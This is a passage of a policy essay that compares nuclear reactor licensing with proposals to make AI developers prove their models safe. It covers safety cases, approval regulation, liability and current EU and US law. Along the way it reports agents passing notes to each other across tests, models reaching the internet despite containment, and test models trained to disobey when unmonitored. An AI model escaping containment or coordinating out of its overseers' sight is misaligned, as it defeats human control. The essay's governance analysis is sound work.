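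METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and it says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NRC does not have this worry, because an applicant cannot get a licence without its review.

### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

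On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published reinforcement learning guidelines on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. It recommended that developers check training tasks by hand, penalize models that exploit the test environment, store transcripts where agents can't alter them, and use their own models to look for ways out of the test environment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour appears at each level of ability. By 18 November, it said that it had introduced safety cases and that it believed training should take place without a live internet connection.

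The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to making separate cases for each stage of an AI system's life, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The July breach supports their objection. The agents learned during training to leave notes for each other and did the most damage with that habit in a later test, so a case limited to either stage could have missed the connection.

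Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, also argue that most AI safety cases are written too late. Developers test a finished model and claim that it is safe because they found no serious problem. In aviation, engineers rely on decisions made throughout an aircraft's design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. OpenAI's attention to training partly addresses this criticism.

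According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who joined METR's investigation, thinks that safety cases encourage poor reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, though they accept that a bad one can become paperwork for approving a decision already made.

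A safety case for the July test would have needed to support the claim that agents could not reach the internet. The obvious evidence was that their computers had no direct connection to it. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published example for going straight from evidence to a claim, with no argument to connect them. For the July test, the argument would have had to cover every machine the agents could reach, including the software server, and everything those machines could reach.

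## Should AI developers carry the burden that reactor applicants carry?

A reactor applicant has to show the NRC that a plant is safe before running it, whereas an AI developer can usually train a model, use it internally and release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a blog post on AI testing, objects to this default because when evaluators look for danger and find none, people assume the model is safe, even though the tests may have missed something.

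The case for moving the burden to the developer does not depend on how likely a disaster is. When a system has no operating record, the absence of past accidents is weak evidence of safety. Like a reactor applicant, the developer also knows the system best and would profit from it, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a federal AI regulator, points out.

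*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) makes a similar argument against the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Under these policies, development continues until tests reveal a dangerous ability, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first produce evidence of safety. Miotti also objects that a company could break its own policy if it feared a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) has since reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead.

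### What developers would have to show, and when

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that a regulator list the main risks from advanced AI and set a limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk model, a company would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. Their example limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major biological weapons threat or a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions.

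These figures are only illustrations, but Wasil and colleagues do not say whether their limits apply per model, per company or per year. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is a rate per year of reactor operation. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per model and the industry released 20 models a year, the risk over 50 years could reach 1%. Wasil and colleagues also say that designs must meet the NRC benchmark, although the Commission refused to make it a licensing requirement.

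*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. The definition excludes rules that require tests but give the regulator no veto, and licences that a company can obtain without testing.

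*Certified Safe* adapts the method that US aviation regulators use for new aircraft. Its proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 needed. Before training, the company would submit the design, a timetable, security arrangements and a forecast of the model's abilities at several points in training. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release and the company would plan a test for each. The regulator would approve the release only if the finished model met every condition.

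Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governments to impose this burden gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case, and eventually wait for permission.

| Proposal | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Evidence that risks are below set limits | No separate step | Evidence that risks are below set limits |
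| *Certified Safe* | Approval of the plan, forecasts and security | A breach unless the regulator has allowed it | Approval after tests of each condition |
| Belfield | Notification, later a safety case and approval | No separate step | Approval based on independent tests |

Reactor licensing fits AI least well in its timing. Under two-step licensing, a company can build a reactor before it has proved the design, because a reactor without fuel can't irradiate anyone. An AI model can become hazardous before it is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a company could cause unacceptable harm by using a powerful model internally, and that merely storing one creates a risk of theft. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the OpenAI training run in September 2026 during which a model reached the internet, or the Hugging Face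 breach, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Training is therefore more like loading fuel than pouring concrete, so there is good reason to require evidence before it starts. At that point, though, the company has no finished model to test. *Certified Safe* would require it to forecast the model's scores at each checkpoint and explain how it arrived at them, and training could be paused if the model turned out more capable than expected. This resembles the holds during a reactor's rise to full power. But methods for forecasting test scores are much better developed than methods for forecasting behaviour, and nobody could have predicted from a test score that agents would leave notes for each other.

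### Hazards that nobody can put a number on

A reactor contains a known quantity of radioactive material, and engineers can calculate how much heat it produces after shutdown. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anything comparable exists for AI. Drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can count cases in large trials. Experts can't assign probabilities to many of the AI harms they have identified, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

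Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting the chance that a model causes a catastrophe to 1 in 100,000. If one new model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe when released, and tests catch 70% of those models, a model that passes still has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing one, which is 30 times the limit. To get below the limit, the tests would have to catch more than 99% of the dangerous models.

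Developers could try to measure how many dangerous models their tests miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest a trial in which testers receive, say, 100 models that behave identically, some of which researchers have trained to disregard instructions when there are signs that nobody is monitoring them. The testers would have to pick these out by examining the models' internal workings. By the rule of three, though, testers would have to catch about 300 dangerous models without a miss to show that a test misses fewer than 1% of them. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of deception that the researchers knew how to create.

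Supporters of the duty can reply that the reactor rules do not require such numbers either. Section 50.43(e) requires "sufficient" data, and many of the judgements behind a licence are qualitative. A developer can also limit the hazard by limiting what the model can reach, much as the NRC can require a remote site for a prototype. Engineers can test whether an agent has a route to the internet far more directly than whether it wishes to cause harm. OpenAI's barriers failed several times between May and September 2026, so evidence that barriers work is hard to get right, but those failures had identifiable causes that engineers could look for in advance.

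I find this reply persuasive as a case for a duty to show that particular safeguards work, but it gives little support to numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe.

### A product that keeps changing

An AI model can change after approval, whereas a drug company sells the same molecule it tested. The developer or a customer can train the model further or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a model has become a new product that needs a new approval. These changes also make it hard to pool evidence, since an incident with one version may reveal little about another. The companies that deploy a model may not have built it and may lack the information to test it properly.

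Reactor regulators face a milder version of this problem. A developer who relies on an earlier authorization must address every change in the design, site and use. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model together with its filters, tools and standing instructions, and require new evidence when any of them changed substantially. That would suit the evidence from OpenAI, whose agents misbehaved far less often in its product set-up than in its research set-up. The regulator would also need the power to withdraw an approval. *Certified Safe* cites the 2024 grounding of Boeing's 737-9 MAX as an example.

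This approach fails once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then alter the model, and no regulator can recall it. The computing threshold is also a crude way to decide which models need approval. *Certified Safe* notes that Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023, outscored the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size. A fixed threshold would let increasingly dangerous models through, so the regulator would have to keep revising it.

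### Whether anyone could meet the duty

Critics also argue that the duty would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. Supporters concede part of this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours putting the burden on developers but acknowledges that safety cases for general-purpose models may be hard to design, because their abilities interact and new ones can appear in use. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that there were few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems.

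The objection is weaker if the standard is less than proof. In the Fermi 1 case, the Supreme Court accepted "reasonable assurance" for a construction permit. A developer of a modest model could meet a standard like that by showing that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Developers can no longer make that argument for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself places at its Critical level for hacking. They have to rely on safeguards instead, and if they can't show that the safeguards work, the rule is meant to delay the model. Miotti would go further and ban training above 10²⁴ operations outside a single international institution. GPT-4 took about 20 times that many, so his proposal really would ban today's leading models.

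A more practical worry is that companies would meet the duty only on paper. A reply in the discussion published with Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that developers should carry the burden, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones. Redwood would rather have companies publish risk reports. The counterargument in the same discussion is that evidence will be sparse and companies can avoid looking for bad news. In that situation, a company that has to show its system is safe would pause, while one that can proceed until someone shows a risk would carry on.

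Nuclear history supports both sides. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, despite formal compliance. But the NRC's reviewers found gaps in the evidence for the AP1000 and NuScale because they had the expertise to question the applicants and the power to withhold approval. A safety case would be worth much less without such a reviewer.

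### Who has to show that there is a danger?

A sceptic can question whether AI developers have this duty. Inventors do not normally have to prove that a new technology is harmless, and a society that had always required this would have lost a great deal. On this view, the people who predict a catastrophe should prove their case first.

One answer is to divide the burden between critics and developers. Critics would have to show that there is a credible way for this kind of system to cause severe harm, and each developer would then have to show that its own system is acceptably safe. For hacking, critics have largely met their burden, since companies' own models have broken into outside organizations. There is much less evidence that AI could cause human extinction, and experts disagree widely about that risk.

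Disagreement does not automatically favour the sceptic, however. Wasil and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. A regulator who gave the 10% figure a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no risk, would still estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit Wasil and colleagues suggest for loss of control.

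This reasoning would justify restrictions on almost anything someone could describe as catastrophic. Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining the end of the world should not by itself trigger the strictest response, and that regulators should also consider how people would react to an emerging threat. A duty based on demonstrated abilities avoids much of this problem because it takes effect when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whatever one believes about extinction.

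The usual alternative is to wait for a disaster. In 1937 a US company sold a liquid medicine containing a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe before they could be sold. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from lighter rules first, but they concede that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn.

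### The cost of delay

Demanding rules can also keep safer products off the market. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* agrees that AI companies should carry the burden but thinks the FDA is a poor model, because it has refused medicines that were comparatively safe and highly effective. Critics of nuclear licensing similarly argue that slow, expensive reviews keep older reactors running in place of designs with passive cooling.

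Licensing seems to be only part of the explanation, since no utility built an AP600 even after its six-year review ended in certification. Delay still does real harm, and the harm could be greater in AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year and a six-year review would amount to a refusal.

Supporters reply that few companies would face the delay. Belfield expected only a handful to be capable of the largest training runs, with each able to do one or two a year, and argued that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. This argument holds only while the threshold stays high enough to exclude smaller developers.

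The burden could also drive developers to countries with looser rules, or leave them behind rivals there. Carpenter and Ezell give a partial counterexample from medicine, where European regulators were once more lenient than the FDA and later moved towards its standards. But the shift took decades, and a dangerous model can cross borders more easily than a drug.

An approval system also needs staff to enforce it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 31% of the promised follow-up studies five years later. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. If Congress required approval for AI without providing that staff, companies would pay for the paperwork and the public would get little protection.

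### What scholars take from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, strategy or international agreements. Only a small and fairly recent group covers domestic safety regulation, which is where the comparison with reactor applicants belongs.

Scholars in that group largely agree that regulators should act before harm occurs, that companies need a strong safety culture, and that an outside body should oversee a system throughout its life. They generally recommend adapting nuclear oversight instead of copying it, because AI models are opaque and their safety goals may be ambiguous.

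Experts disagree much more about international control. Many authors have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most analyses stress its limits, since inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. Some think governments could track advanced chips instead. Leading supporters of that idea acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, and that a thief can copy a trained model without the chips that produced it.

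Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, for example by showing which policies would not work for AI. Some of the usual objections to the comparison are about nuclear weapons. Private companies own most US power reactors and still need a licence, so the objection that private companies lead AI while governments controlled the early nuclear programmes does not fit civilian power. Kierans and colleagues chose civilian power for their comparison for similar reasons.

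The agreement Hatz found is weaker evidence than it looks, because she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. That leaves out most people who consider the comparison useless.

### What the law requires now

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer does not need approval to release it.

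The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to affirmative safety. Companies that sign its safety chapter still decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable, but they promise to do so before release and to send the EU's AI Office a report with their reasons. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before sale for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

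California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use. A company can break the law by not following its framework, but the state does not judge beforehand whether the framework is good enough.

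New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor negotiated is closer to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to convince a regulator that a model is safe before training, internal use or release.

Courts may impose a duty of care after something goes wrong. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though few tugboats carried one. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent even if it took the same precautions as its competitors. The threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a company cannot fully compensate people for losses larger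 than its assets.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would assess the risks with their own money at stake. Some scrutiny would then happen earlier, because a cautious insurer would want evidence before issuing a policy. For the worst accidents, the proposal would face the same limit that Congress faced in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act to cap nuclear operators' liability at what insurance could cover.
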